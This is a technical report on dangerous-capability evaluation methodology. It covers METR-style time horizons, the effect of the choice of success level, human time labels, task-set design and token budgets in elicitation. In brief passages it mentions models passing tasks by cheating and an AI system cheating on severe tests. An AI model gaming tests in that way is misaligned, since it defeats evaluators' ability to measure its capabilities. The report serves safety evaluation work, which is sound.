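Most of the advantage of the 80% horizon depends on the assumption that weak elicitation sharply lowers scores on hard tasks but barely affects scores on easy ones. If better elicitation instead doubles *h* from 4 hours to 8 and leaves the slope unchanged, as in the earlier comparison of two teams, the 80% horizon also doubles, from 1 hour to 2. The weaker setup then has a bias of 0.69 at every level, and the 50% horizon has the smaller total error however many tasks there are. Pass rates on 15-minute tasks would barely differ between the two setups, so close agreement on easy tasks is poor evidence that a horizon calculated from them is right.

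An evaluator can check which pattern applies by running the same tasks with a weaker and a stronger setup and comparing how much each horizon rises. If the 80% horizon rises by a smaller factor than the 50% horizon, easier tasks offer some protection. This check can't rule out a better method that neither setup includes.

The measured curve is steeper than the true one because more success is lost on hard tasks. Its slope is about 1.3 around the measured 50% horizon and 1.05 around the measured 80% horizon. With these slopes in the variance formula instead of 1, the 50% and 80% levels are equal at 17 tasks rather than 12.

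The formula also treats the tasks as independent. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and results within a family tend to be similar, so 30 tasks from five families provide far less evidence than 30 unrelated ones. Errors in the human-time labels add further bias, which the example leaves out.

Squared error weights overestimates and underestimates equally, but underestimates are worse when claiming that a model can't do something. If the errors are roughly normal on the log scale, the chance that the reading is less than half the true value is as follows.

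| Tasks near the level | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 28% |
| 10 | 28% | 37% |

On this measure, the 80% horizon does better even with 10 tasks. Its extra sampling error can make the model look either stronger or weaker than it is, while missed elicitation always makes it look weaker. An evaluator who mainly worries about missing a dangerous model therefore has a reason to accept the noisier 80% horizon, as long as missed elicitation reduces success in a pattern similar to the example's.

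### What a 50% success rate consists of

METR's results for GPT-5 showed that the 50% horizon mostly describes a mix of tasks, with about a third that the model always passes, a third that it always fails and a third that it sometimes passes. The horizon is easy to misread as the task length at which every attempt has a 50% chance of success.

This changes how often repeated runs succeed. If every task were a coin toss, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If GPT-5 has even odds only on its mixed third, two runs of the same task would both succeed 42% of the time, because a task it passes once is probably one it always passes. For the same reason, retrying helps less than the headline rate suggests. Five attempts at a coin-toss task would produce at least one success 97% of the time, compared with 66% for a task from GPT-5's mix.

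The pattern holds well beyond GPT-5. Across METR's data, Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, whereas this would have happened in about 60% of sets if the runs had been independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With independent runs and a slope of 1, it would have been 5.3 times shorter.

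Zhao also proves that the success curve alone isn't enough to determine how failures arise. A curve with a slope of 1 or less is compatible with both a risk of failure that stays constant during a task and one that rises. Agreement between repeated runs can help separate these cases, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. The fitted curve is therefore not a substitute for the results on individual tasks.

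Repeated runs also do little to make up for a shortage of tasks. METR launches six runs per task. With GPT-5's mix, six runs on each of 30 tasks provide about as much information as one run on each of 42 tasks, rather than the 180 they would equal if the runs were independent. Unlimited runs would raise this only to 45. The runs still help identify which tasks belong to which third, but six are too few to be sure, since a task with a 90% success rate would pass all six about half the time.

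The tasks that a model always fails matter most for elicitation, because one missing tool might block many of them. If a fix turned half of GPT-5's consistent failures into consistent successes, the pass rate would rise from 50% to 67%. That would double the odds of success and, with a slope of 1, the horizon. An evaluator may learn more about the elicitation gap by reading the transcripts of these failures than by paying for more runs.

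### Limits on moving to easier tasks

METR gives several reasons against reporting a 99% horizon, which an evaluator might consider if easier tasks reduce the bias. In its January note, METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of difficulty. The figure matches a simple calculation. A model with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so claiming a rate above 99% with 95% confidence takes a perfect score on roughly 300 tasks. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks for the whole scale. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind that the model would fail in actual use.

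The tasks also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken or scored wrongly, even a perfect model can't score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. The tasks would have to be very short too, which makes them harder to design and to time. For the invented model, the 99% horizon is 2.4 minutes, near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in which Fithian found that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty.

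This flat stretch can affect the 80% horizon too. With a slope of 1, any model whose 50% horizon is between 8 minutes and 2 hours has an 80% horizon within the flat stretch. Today's leading models are above that range on METR's software tasks, but evaluators may still encounter the problem with smaller models or in domains where horizons are much shorter.

High reliability matters most for delegating work. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. An attacker who can retry needs a much lower success rate, and a harm that requires ten successful tasks in a row needs a rate somewhere in between. If success on each task were independent, a model with an 80% success rate per task would complete all ten 11% of the time, and one with a 99% rate would do so 90% of the time.

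A less obvious limit is that METR calculates its 50% and 80% horizons from the same two parameters of the fitted curve, *h* and *b*, so reporting both horizons gives the same information as reporting *h* and *b*. METR acknowledges in its note that improving on tasks near a model's 20% horizon can lower its 80% horizon.

In the worked example, fitting METR's curve to the four measured rates, with equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty, gives an 80% horizon of 47 minutes. If the evaluator then fixes a fault that affected only the 16-hour tasks, success on them might rise from 6% to 20%. The fitted curve would become flatter, and the 80% horizon would fall to 43 minutes although nothing changed on the 1-hour tasks.

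Easy tasks can affect the hard end in the same way. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. The choice among reasonable curves also changed the model's 80% horizon by a factor of about 2, compared with 1.5 for its 50% horizon. An 80% horizon taken from a fitted curve therefore isn't necessarily more reliable than a 50% horizon. METR would prefer a more flexible curve for high success rates, but it doesn't have enough tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

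Evaluators also have to say whether 80% success refers to all tasks of a given length or to one of typical difficulty. Some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length, so averaging over all of them gives a flatter curve of success against length than the curve for a typical task. The average therefore falls to 80% at a shorter length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, and Zhao attributes the discrepancy to this distinction. The two curves reach 50% at roughly the same length if hard and easy tasks balance out, so the ambiguity matters much less there.

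The choice of success level has mattered little so far for tracking growth. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207 days. The choice does matter when an evaluator compares a single model with a threshold.

### Choosing a main figure and a secondary one

To claim that a model is below a threshold, an evaluator should report the 80% horizon as the main figure and the 50% horizon as the secondary one, provided that the 80% horizon changes by a smaller factor when elicitation improves and that there are enough independent tasks around it. In the worked example, 12 to 17 tasks were enough to break even, so 30 is a reasonable target. If either condition fails, the 50% horizon should be the main figure, with an explicit allowance for missed elicitation, and the 80% horizon should be secondary. A 99% horizon should be neither unless the task set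 meets METR's requirements. The evaluator should write down this rule before the main test and check the first condition on a separate development set, for the same reason that they set the safety margin before seeing the score.

The evaluator should estimate the 80% horizon from pass rates on tasks near that level, because an estimate from the fitted curve also depends on results at the far end of the scale. The evaluator should report both horizons, along with how many tasks the model always passed, always failed and sometimes passed. A verified success is enough to support a claim of ability without these figures.

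If the developer has set its threshold as a 50% horizon, as in the earlier 40-hour example, an evaluator whose main figure is the 80% horizon has to convert it. With a slope of 1, the conversion multiplies by 4, so the earlier reading of 0.8 hours becomes 3.2 hours. This is closer to the true 50% horizon of 4 hours than the direct reading of 2.5. The result depends heavily on the slope: a slope of 0.8 would give 4.5 hours, and a slope of 1.2 would give 2.5. The model's own fitted slope is a bad source, because weak elicitation on hard tasks makes it too steep, which makes the converted figure too low again.

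A slope shared by many models is better than a separate slope for each. METR found that the shared slope predicted results on unseen task families more accurately, and Fithian found the same on 11 of 12 measures. But if testers under-elicited all of those models on hard tasks, the shared slope is also too steep and the converted figure is still too low. When the converted figure and the direct 50% reading disagree, the evaluator should compare the larger one with the threshold.

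## Building a task set whose difficulty is known

A time horizon is measured in human hours, so a wrong label for how long a task takes people distorts it just as a wrong score does. Accurate labels are also expensive, and their cost rises steeply for the longer tasks that matter most for safety. METR has documented in unusual detail how it built its own task set, including what went badly.

### Deciding what belongs in the set

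The first step is to define the kinds of task the set should contain. METR's January 2026 set combines 66 very short tasks, 157 longer ones from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, in which the model has to optimise something. METR meant the set to cover the skills that research and software engineering require, but did not choose tasks by rigid criteria. After revising the set, METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty than the old ones, which changed the quantity it was estimating. A written definition helps to prevent such a shift. It should state the subject matter, what counts as success, and what share of tasks should have complications such as a changing environment.

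The evaluator also has to decide whose time the labels measure. METR's labels use the time of a generally skilled programmer. Naam points out that an expert in the field could often finish much sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. A task that takes the programmer 40 hours might then take the expert 4, so a 40-hour threshold would correspond to a much longer task if the labels measured experts' time. Either convention can work, as long as the threshold and the labels use the same one.

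Even careful builders have to repair many of their tasks. In the January revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed another 53, together 40% of a set it had used for published results since March 2025. In most cases the description was confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could easily pass by cheating. For 26 of the 53 changed tasks, METR revised the recorded time a human needs to complete the task.

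### Timing people and combining their times

METR combines people's times with a geometric mean because they differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts. For *n* successful times, the label is the *n*th root of their product. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the label is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5.

In its March 2026 analysis, METR estimated how noisy these times are. It modeled each one as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated the size of that factor from tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single timings fell within a factor of 3 of the true length. For a task with a true length of 4 hours, that means between 1 hour 20 minutes and 12 hours.

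The noise in a single timing has a standard deviation of 0.78 on a natural-log scale. Averaging *n* timings divides the standard deviation by √*n*, which gives the following accuracy.

| Successful timings per task | Factor within which 80% of labels fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 |

When a task is timed more than once, the second timing helps most. If tasks cost nothing to build, 30 tasks timed once would give a more precise horizon than 10 tasks timed three times, because the result would also depend less on which tasks happened to be in the set. But label noise also biases the success curve, and adding equally noisy tasks doesn't remove that bias, so a few repeat timings near the level of the main figure are worth paying for.

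METR labels each task with the mean time of successful human attempts. This leaves out failed attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the labels on hard tasks too short and could also change the doubling time.

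An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to tasks of all lengths and recording every attempt, including how long people worked before they gave up.

### Estimating the tasks that nobody has finished

Timing one person on each of 30 two-hour tasks takes 60 hours of paid work if everyone succeeds. Doing the same for 30 tasks of 128 hours each takes 3,840 hours, or 23 months of one person's working time. When METR has no successful timing for a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert.

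METR checked the accuracy of these estimates on tasks that had both an estimate and a later successful timing. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, so a task that takes 4 hours could get a label of 1 hour or 16 hours. The check may overstate the estimates' accuracy, because it covers only tasks that somebody finished, and researchers probably estimate less accurately for tasks that nobody who tried could finish.

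Most of the longest tasks rely on estimates like these. Before the January revision, METR had timed 43% (6 of 14) of the tasks of 8 hours or more. After it, the share was 16% (5 of 31), even though the set as a whole improved.

### Why the longest labels tend to be too high

Random errors in labels don't cancel out at the top of the scale. Suppose a set has 40 tasks that really take 4 hours and 5 that really take 16, and a researcher estimates all of them with the accuracy that METR found. About 9% of the 4-hour tasks (three or four) and half of the 16-hour tasks (two or three) will get labels of 16 hours or more. Most of the tasks with those labels are then really 4-hour tasks, because there were more 4-hour tasks to mislabel.

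A model that can do 4-hour tasks will pass some tasks whose labels are too long, and so seem to have a much longer horizon than it does. METR thinks that its 50% horizons for the strongest models are probably too high for this reason. Noise in the labels lowers 80% horizons, because the model fails long tasks whose labels are too short, and failing tasks that look easy flattens the fitted curve.

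METR tried two corrections. The first was a cap that lowered every label above 8 hours to 8 hours, because several tasks in the set very likely do take at least that long. The cap reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons. Shortening labels lowers horizons almost by definition, but some models still had horizons above 8 hours, so METR concluded that gross overestimates of a few tasks didn't cause the long horizons. However, the cap can't correct overestimated labels below 8 hours, such as a 6-hour label on a 2-hour task.

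METR then tried a noise-correction method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It made 200 copies of the data at each of several levels of added noise, refitted the success curve to every copy, and measured how the horizon grew as the noise increased. It then ran that trend backward to estimate the horizon with no noise at all. Let λ be the added noise as a multiple of the noise already in the labels. METR fitted

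$$\frac{\text{horizon with added noise}}{\text{observed horizon}} = e^{\beta\lambda}$$

and set λ to −1. With METR's usual curve, this lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, whereas with one slope shared by all models the reduction was only 6%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction hardly changed the 50% horizon.

This correction is very uncertain. Doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon for Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR roughly judged that noise inflates the leading models' 50% horizons and that they should be cut by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. It thought 80% horizons should perhaps rise by 20%.

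ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts raises horizons by about as much as METR's noise correction lowers them. An evaluator therefore can't assume that uncorrected labels make the horizon too low or too high, and would do better to report it under both corrections.

### Spacing the tasks and limiting the weight of similar ones

Success depends on the ratio between a task's length and the model's horizon, so tasks should be evenly spaced on a log scale, with as many between 4 and 16 hours as between 1 and 4. An evaluator who wants 30 independent tasks in every fourfold band from 15 minutes to 256 hours needs 150 tasks across five bands. Fithian found that difficulty for models rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises, so that range needs fewer tasks.

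Similar tasks each need less weight than unrelated ones, because a model that can do one can usually do the others. METR groups its tasks into families of 1 to 20 and gives each task a weight of 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR found that dropping this weighting changed its results by less than 10%, but the weighting could matter far more in a small set dominated by one large family.

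A task set with few tasks at some difficulty levels can produce a precise-looking number that depends on a handful of tasks. One critic counted only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long in METR's 2025 data and complained that they had largely decided how that year's leading models compared. If those 14 tasks were used alone, a model that went from passing 7 to passing 8 would raise its odds of success by a third, and with a slope of 1 its implied horizon would also rise by a third. METR fits its curve to the whole set, which reduces the effect of any one task in the middle of the scale.

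Individual tasks affect the result more at the top of the difficulty range, where there are fewer of them. METR's set includes 34 tasks with public descriptions, and METR recalculated each model's time horizon without them. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, almost entirely because the five RE-Bench problems were removed. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at optimisation. An evaluator who had left out RE-Bench for an unrelated reason would have published a much lower figure.

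### What changed when METR revised its tasks

In its January 2026 revision, METR ran some of the same models on both the old and new task sets, a rare comparison that shows how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. The table shows these models' 50% horizons.

| Model | Original set | January 2026 set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
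| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Almost all of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but together they showed faster progress since 2023. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 34 times as long as that of the November version of GPT-4 on the original set, and 89 times as long on the new one. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it hadn't run on the new tasks.

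METR switched its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AISI developed. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, it ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. On the new task set, three models had nearly the same horizons in both systems. METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

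A developer that sets its threshold in hours should specify the version of the task set. When METR changed its tasks, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose 55%, bringing it closer to a fixed threshold even though the model was the same. Evaluators who revise a task set should rerun several older models on it before comparing a new model's horizon with an older threshold or trend.

### METR's update of November 2026

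METR's next revision, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, covers publicly available models. The human times for its new, much longer tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. The faster growth of recent years has therefore continued on longer tasks, although Faisal's figures are second-hand, from reporting by The Information.

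Time labels are still a weakness for tasks this long. If estimates of week-long tasks are as noisy as METR's earlier ones, 80% of them fall within a factor of 4 of the actual time, so a task labeled 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. The upper end of that range is close to the 167 hours at which Kwa and colleagues could no longer rule out catastrophic harm. Errors in individual labels partly average out over many tasks, but an error common to all the labels does not, and researchers could easily share one when they estimate tasks that nobody has timed.

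Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

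Human time is a poor measure of difficulty for tasks such as designing an evaluation. A bad evaluation can take as long to design as a good one, so the hours spent don't show how hard it is to design a good one. Scoring also needs expert judges, who may disagree. Such tasks are harder to train on too, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A set made up only of tasks that a program can check therefore samples the work that training improves most. This matters more for an evaluation of AI research, where someone has to choose which question to pursue, than for one of hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't.

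OpenAI's internal data also suggest that ability on benchmark tasks carries over only partly to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's 2-to-4-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures imply a 50% horizon of 2 to 3 hours, compared with about a week in METR's update. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

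Part of the gap may come from the labels, because OpenAI's researchers already know their own projects and METR's contractors don't. Naam argues this can't explain the whole gap. At an 80% success rate, he puts it at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, well above the tenfold advantage an expert might have. His benchmark figure is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, so the exact factors deserve little weight. But an evaluator who wants to predict what a model could do inside an AI company should include some tasks from such companies' real work.

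### How far above the model the tasks must reach

Evaluators need tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes. Lee calls this bracketing the model's ability and notes that METR struggled to put an upper bound on Claude Opus 4.6's ability once it had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. With a slope of 1, a model passes 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, so a set that extends to that length will usually contain enough failures to locate the horizon.

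The set also has to stay hard enough for as long as the evaluator uses it. Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every 3.6 months, and the evaluator wants to use the set for a year. By the end of the year, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, to 400 hours. The longest tasks have to be four times that length, or 1,600 hours, which is nearly ten months of human work. Even if horizons doubled only every 7 months, the set would need tasks of about 525 hours, and no evaluator will time people on many tasks that long.

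A METR employee anticipated this problem in early 2026 in the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The essay describes agents that completed, imperfectly, some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. The employee doubted that METR could create enough new software tasks to measure true horizons through the end of the year. METR did extend its range, but it concluded in November that measurement is getting harder, which suggests the doubt was reasonable.

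Projects like the compiler are a practical source of very long tasks because a detailed specification makes the result easy to check. Real work rarely comes with such a specification, so these projects are also a biased source. An evaluator who uses them should report separate pass rates for them and for messier tasks of the same length.

### Dividing effort between the frontier and the top of the scale

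*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a mathematical argument against dropping very long tasks to concentrate on the range where measurements are good. An evaluator might reasonably want to drop them because they cost so much and their labels are so uncertain.

They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity, *y*. Tests have a sensitivity *r*(*y*) at each level, which is the rate at which they detect that a model has reached it. Tests above the model's true level always fail, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the threshold is *y*\* and the model's true level is *y*, the chance of detecting that the model has crossed the threshold is

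$$P(\text{detect}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level contribute to the integral. Tests below the threshold, however good, cannot show that a model has crossed it.

In Bova and colleagues' illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With strong tests at every level, evaluators detect a crossing after the model has advanced another 0.5 units on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, the average delay is 1.5 units, and the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 10%. They then cut the sensitivity to almost nothing above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The chance of a miss becomes about 10% with the strong tests and 40% with the weak ones. If the threshold lies above the point where testing drops off, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% with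 either set of tests.

Testing only the severe capabilities fails in a different way, because it would leave developers little time to prepare safeguards. When Bova and colleagues reversed the sensitivities, so that nearly all the effort went above level 6, evaluators had almost no idea how capable models were until the models had passed the threshold.

A hypothetical example shows why dividing the effort works well. Suppose the current model is at level 4, the threshold is at 6, and the evaluator has 10 units of sensitivity to spread over the scale. The evaluator can put all 10 into levels 3 to 5, all 10 into levels 6 to 8, or 5 into each range.

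| Where the effort goes | Average estimate of the current model (true level 4) | Chance of detecting a later model at level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 3 to 5 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Levels 6 to 8 | 0 | 99% |
| Half to each | 3.4 | 92% |

Splitting effort between the top of the difficulty range and the current model's level keeps most of both benefits, because extra effort at the top has diminishing returns. Doubling the effort there raises the chance of detection only from 92% to 99%, while using that extra effort at the current model's level makes the estimate there useful. Bova and colleagues likewise recommend balancing tests near the current frontier with tests of more severe capabilities.

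The right split depends on sensitivities that nobody has measured and on how soon AI systems might reach the threshold. The model used here also leaves out false alarms, although an AI system can cheat on a severe test as well as on an easy one. Still, the argument for keeping some tasks at the top of the difficulty range doesn't require accurate difficulty labels for those tasks. A verified success on a month-long intrusion would be alarming whether the true human time was 100 hours or 300.

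The formula's most optimistic implication is that adding tests at a given level always raises the chance of detection there. This holds only if the new tests can detect what the old ones missed. Ten month-long tasks that all run on the same faulty scaffold may detect little more than one would.

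## Eliciting the model until the score stops rising

Evaluators can find and fix several ordinary problems before the main test. The scaffold may be faulty, or the model may misread its instructions, refuse the task or run out of tokens halfway through. These problems can hide a lot of ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until the score looks right can get almost any score, so elicitation needs a fixed order of steps and a rule for when to stop.

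### From development tasks to a frozen setup

METR's staff first use a small development set of tasks to learn how the new model behaves, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. Candidate scaffolds range from ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result, to commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR then runs the chosen setup on a separate, larger test set.

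The two sets have to stay separate because some fixes help only with the tasks that prompted them. Suppose a model keeps overlooking a log file, and the evaluator adds a reminder to the prompt. The reminder may help the model solve five tasks with such a file and make no difference on the others. If those five tasks are in the test set, the score rises even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about the model. AISI's checklist includes a safeguard against this. It also includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, and recording both the changes that helped and those that didn't, so that the next team doesn't repeat the unsuccessful ones.

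Most of the work on the development set is reading transcripts of failed runs. The evaluator may find a tool that returned an error, output that the scaffold cut off, or a model that gave up with most of its budget left. A competent attacker would notice and fix all of these. AISI also wants its researchers to check that the model uses its tools properly and to try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. It treats the parts of this work that rely more on intuition as evolving norms, so two careful teams may end up with different setups.

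To avoid refusals, the evaluator should use a helpful-only version of the model if the developer can supply one. Otherwise, the evaluator should report refusals separately from failures.

The evaluator then sets the token budget, the number of attempts, and the feedback the model gets after each one. These choices should match the attacker's circumstances. Someone attacking a server usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, so in a cyber test the evaluator can reasonably tell the model whether it has succeeded and let it continue if it hasn't. Immediate feedback is less realistic in a test of laboratory work, where it may take weeks to find out whether a protocol worked.

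Once the score stops rising, the evaluator freezes the setup and runs the test tasks, changing only what is broken. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish within a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the software fails, some tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious runs. METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. AISI's 2026 research suggests that many evaluators have been giving models too few.

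### What larger budgets added

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests by AISI and Irregular, another group that evaluates models' cyber skills. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far above the usual limits. AISI's scaffold used compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long run with a summary so that the run doesn't exceed the amount of text the model can handle at once.

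Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. In a suite of 71 tasks, that is about six that a 10-million-token test would have recorded as beyond every model. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, that is about 18 points for every tenfold increase, with no sign of levelling off.

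McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work at AISI to other subjects. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations). Adding AISI's earlier results on the 71 cyber tasks and a simulated attack on a company network brought the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

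In the main experiment, each run had between 5 and 30 million tokens, with compaction, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the scaffold told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A run ended early if a second model judged that the last three or more submissions meant the same thing.

The table gives the average gain from the usual published budget to the largest one tested. The last column is each gain divided by the increase in budget, measured on a logarithmic scale.

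| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

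McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks gain little from raising the token budget above its usual level. For TerminalBench, this is largely because the usual budget is already close to the largest they tested. Between those two budgets, the score was still rising nearly as fast as on FrontierMath, though this estimate is rough. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from a lower budget and reports much larger gains. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks and by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million.

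Extra attempts raised scores on all five benchmarks. Compared with the first answer alone, the gain ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 25 points when the model learned whether it was right and 9 when it didn't. An evaluator who allows one answer and gives no feedback is therefore testing a much weaker attacker than one who can check results and try again.

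### Newer models and fixed budgets

AISI finds that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a test with a fixed budget understates newer models' capabilities more. This makes progress look slower than it is, and it affects estimated time horizons as well as scores.

The evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens is strong on the cyber tasks and weaker elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's release date and how much its score rose with each tenfold increase in tokens, once it had begun to succeed. The correlation was 0.94 across ten models on the cyber tasks, 0.6 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Each of the non-cyber benchmarks had only six models. If release date had no effect, a correlation of 0.6 or stronger, in either direction, would still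 appear about 14% of the time.

Newer models also solved tasks with fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues could check. A given token limit therefore becomes more generous for tasks that models could already do, but it cuts off harder tasks that they have only just become able to do. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, so the right budgets for today's models are probably higher than the study's curves suggest.

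### Whether harder tasks gain more

If a larger budget has more effect on harder tasks, a fixed limit distorts the hard end of the success curve more than the easy end. In that case, an 80% horizon is safer to report than a 50% horizon. The evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests that the effect does grow with difficulty.

The longest tasks run out of token budget first, while short ones still get a full attempt. The best support for this comes from the number of tokens that successful runs used. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each. The tokens needed grew in proportion to the time a human takes on the task, raised to a power between roughly 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a human 40 times as long would therefore need between 13 and 40 times as many tokens.

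AISI also gives round figures of millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. That is about a thousand times as many tokens for a task 40 times as long, a far steeper rise than the fitted power implies. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no model solved within the limits, which may be the ones that need the most tokens. An evaluator can use the relationship to choose a starting budget, but shouldn't rely on it to show that the budget was large enough.

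The benchmark results are less clear. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' gains were concentrated on the harder tasks in the cyber suite, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, they found no such pattern when they looked at which tasks the models could solve. These results compare generations of models, each with its full budget, so they don't directly show how much a larger budget helps one model at each difficulty. They also measured difficulty by how often models succeed, not by how long the tasks take people.

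Extra tokens may also not help on a hard task. AISI suspects that larger token budgets help most when the model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. A task far beyond the model's ability stays unsolved at any budget. The gain from more tokens is therefore probably largest on tasks somewhat above the model's comfortable range, and smaller again on the hardest tasks. The evaluator has to measure how the gain varies with difficulty on a given task set.

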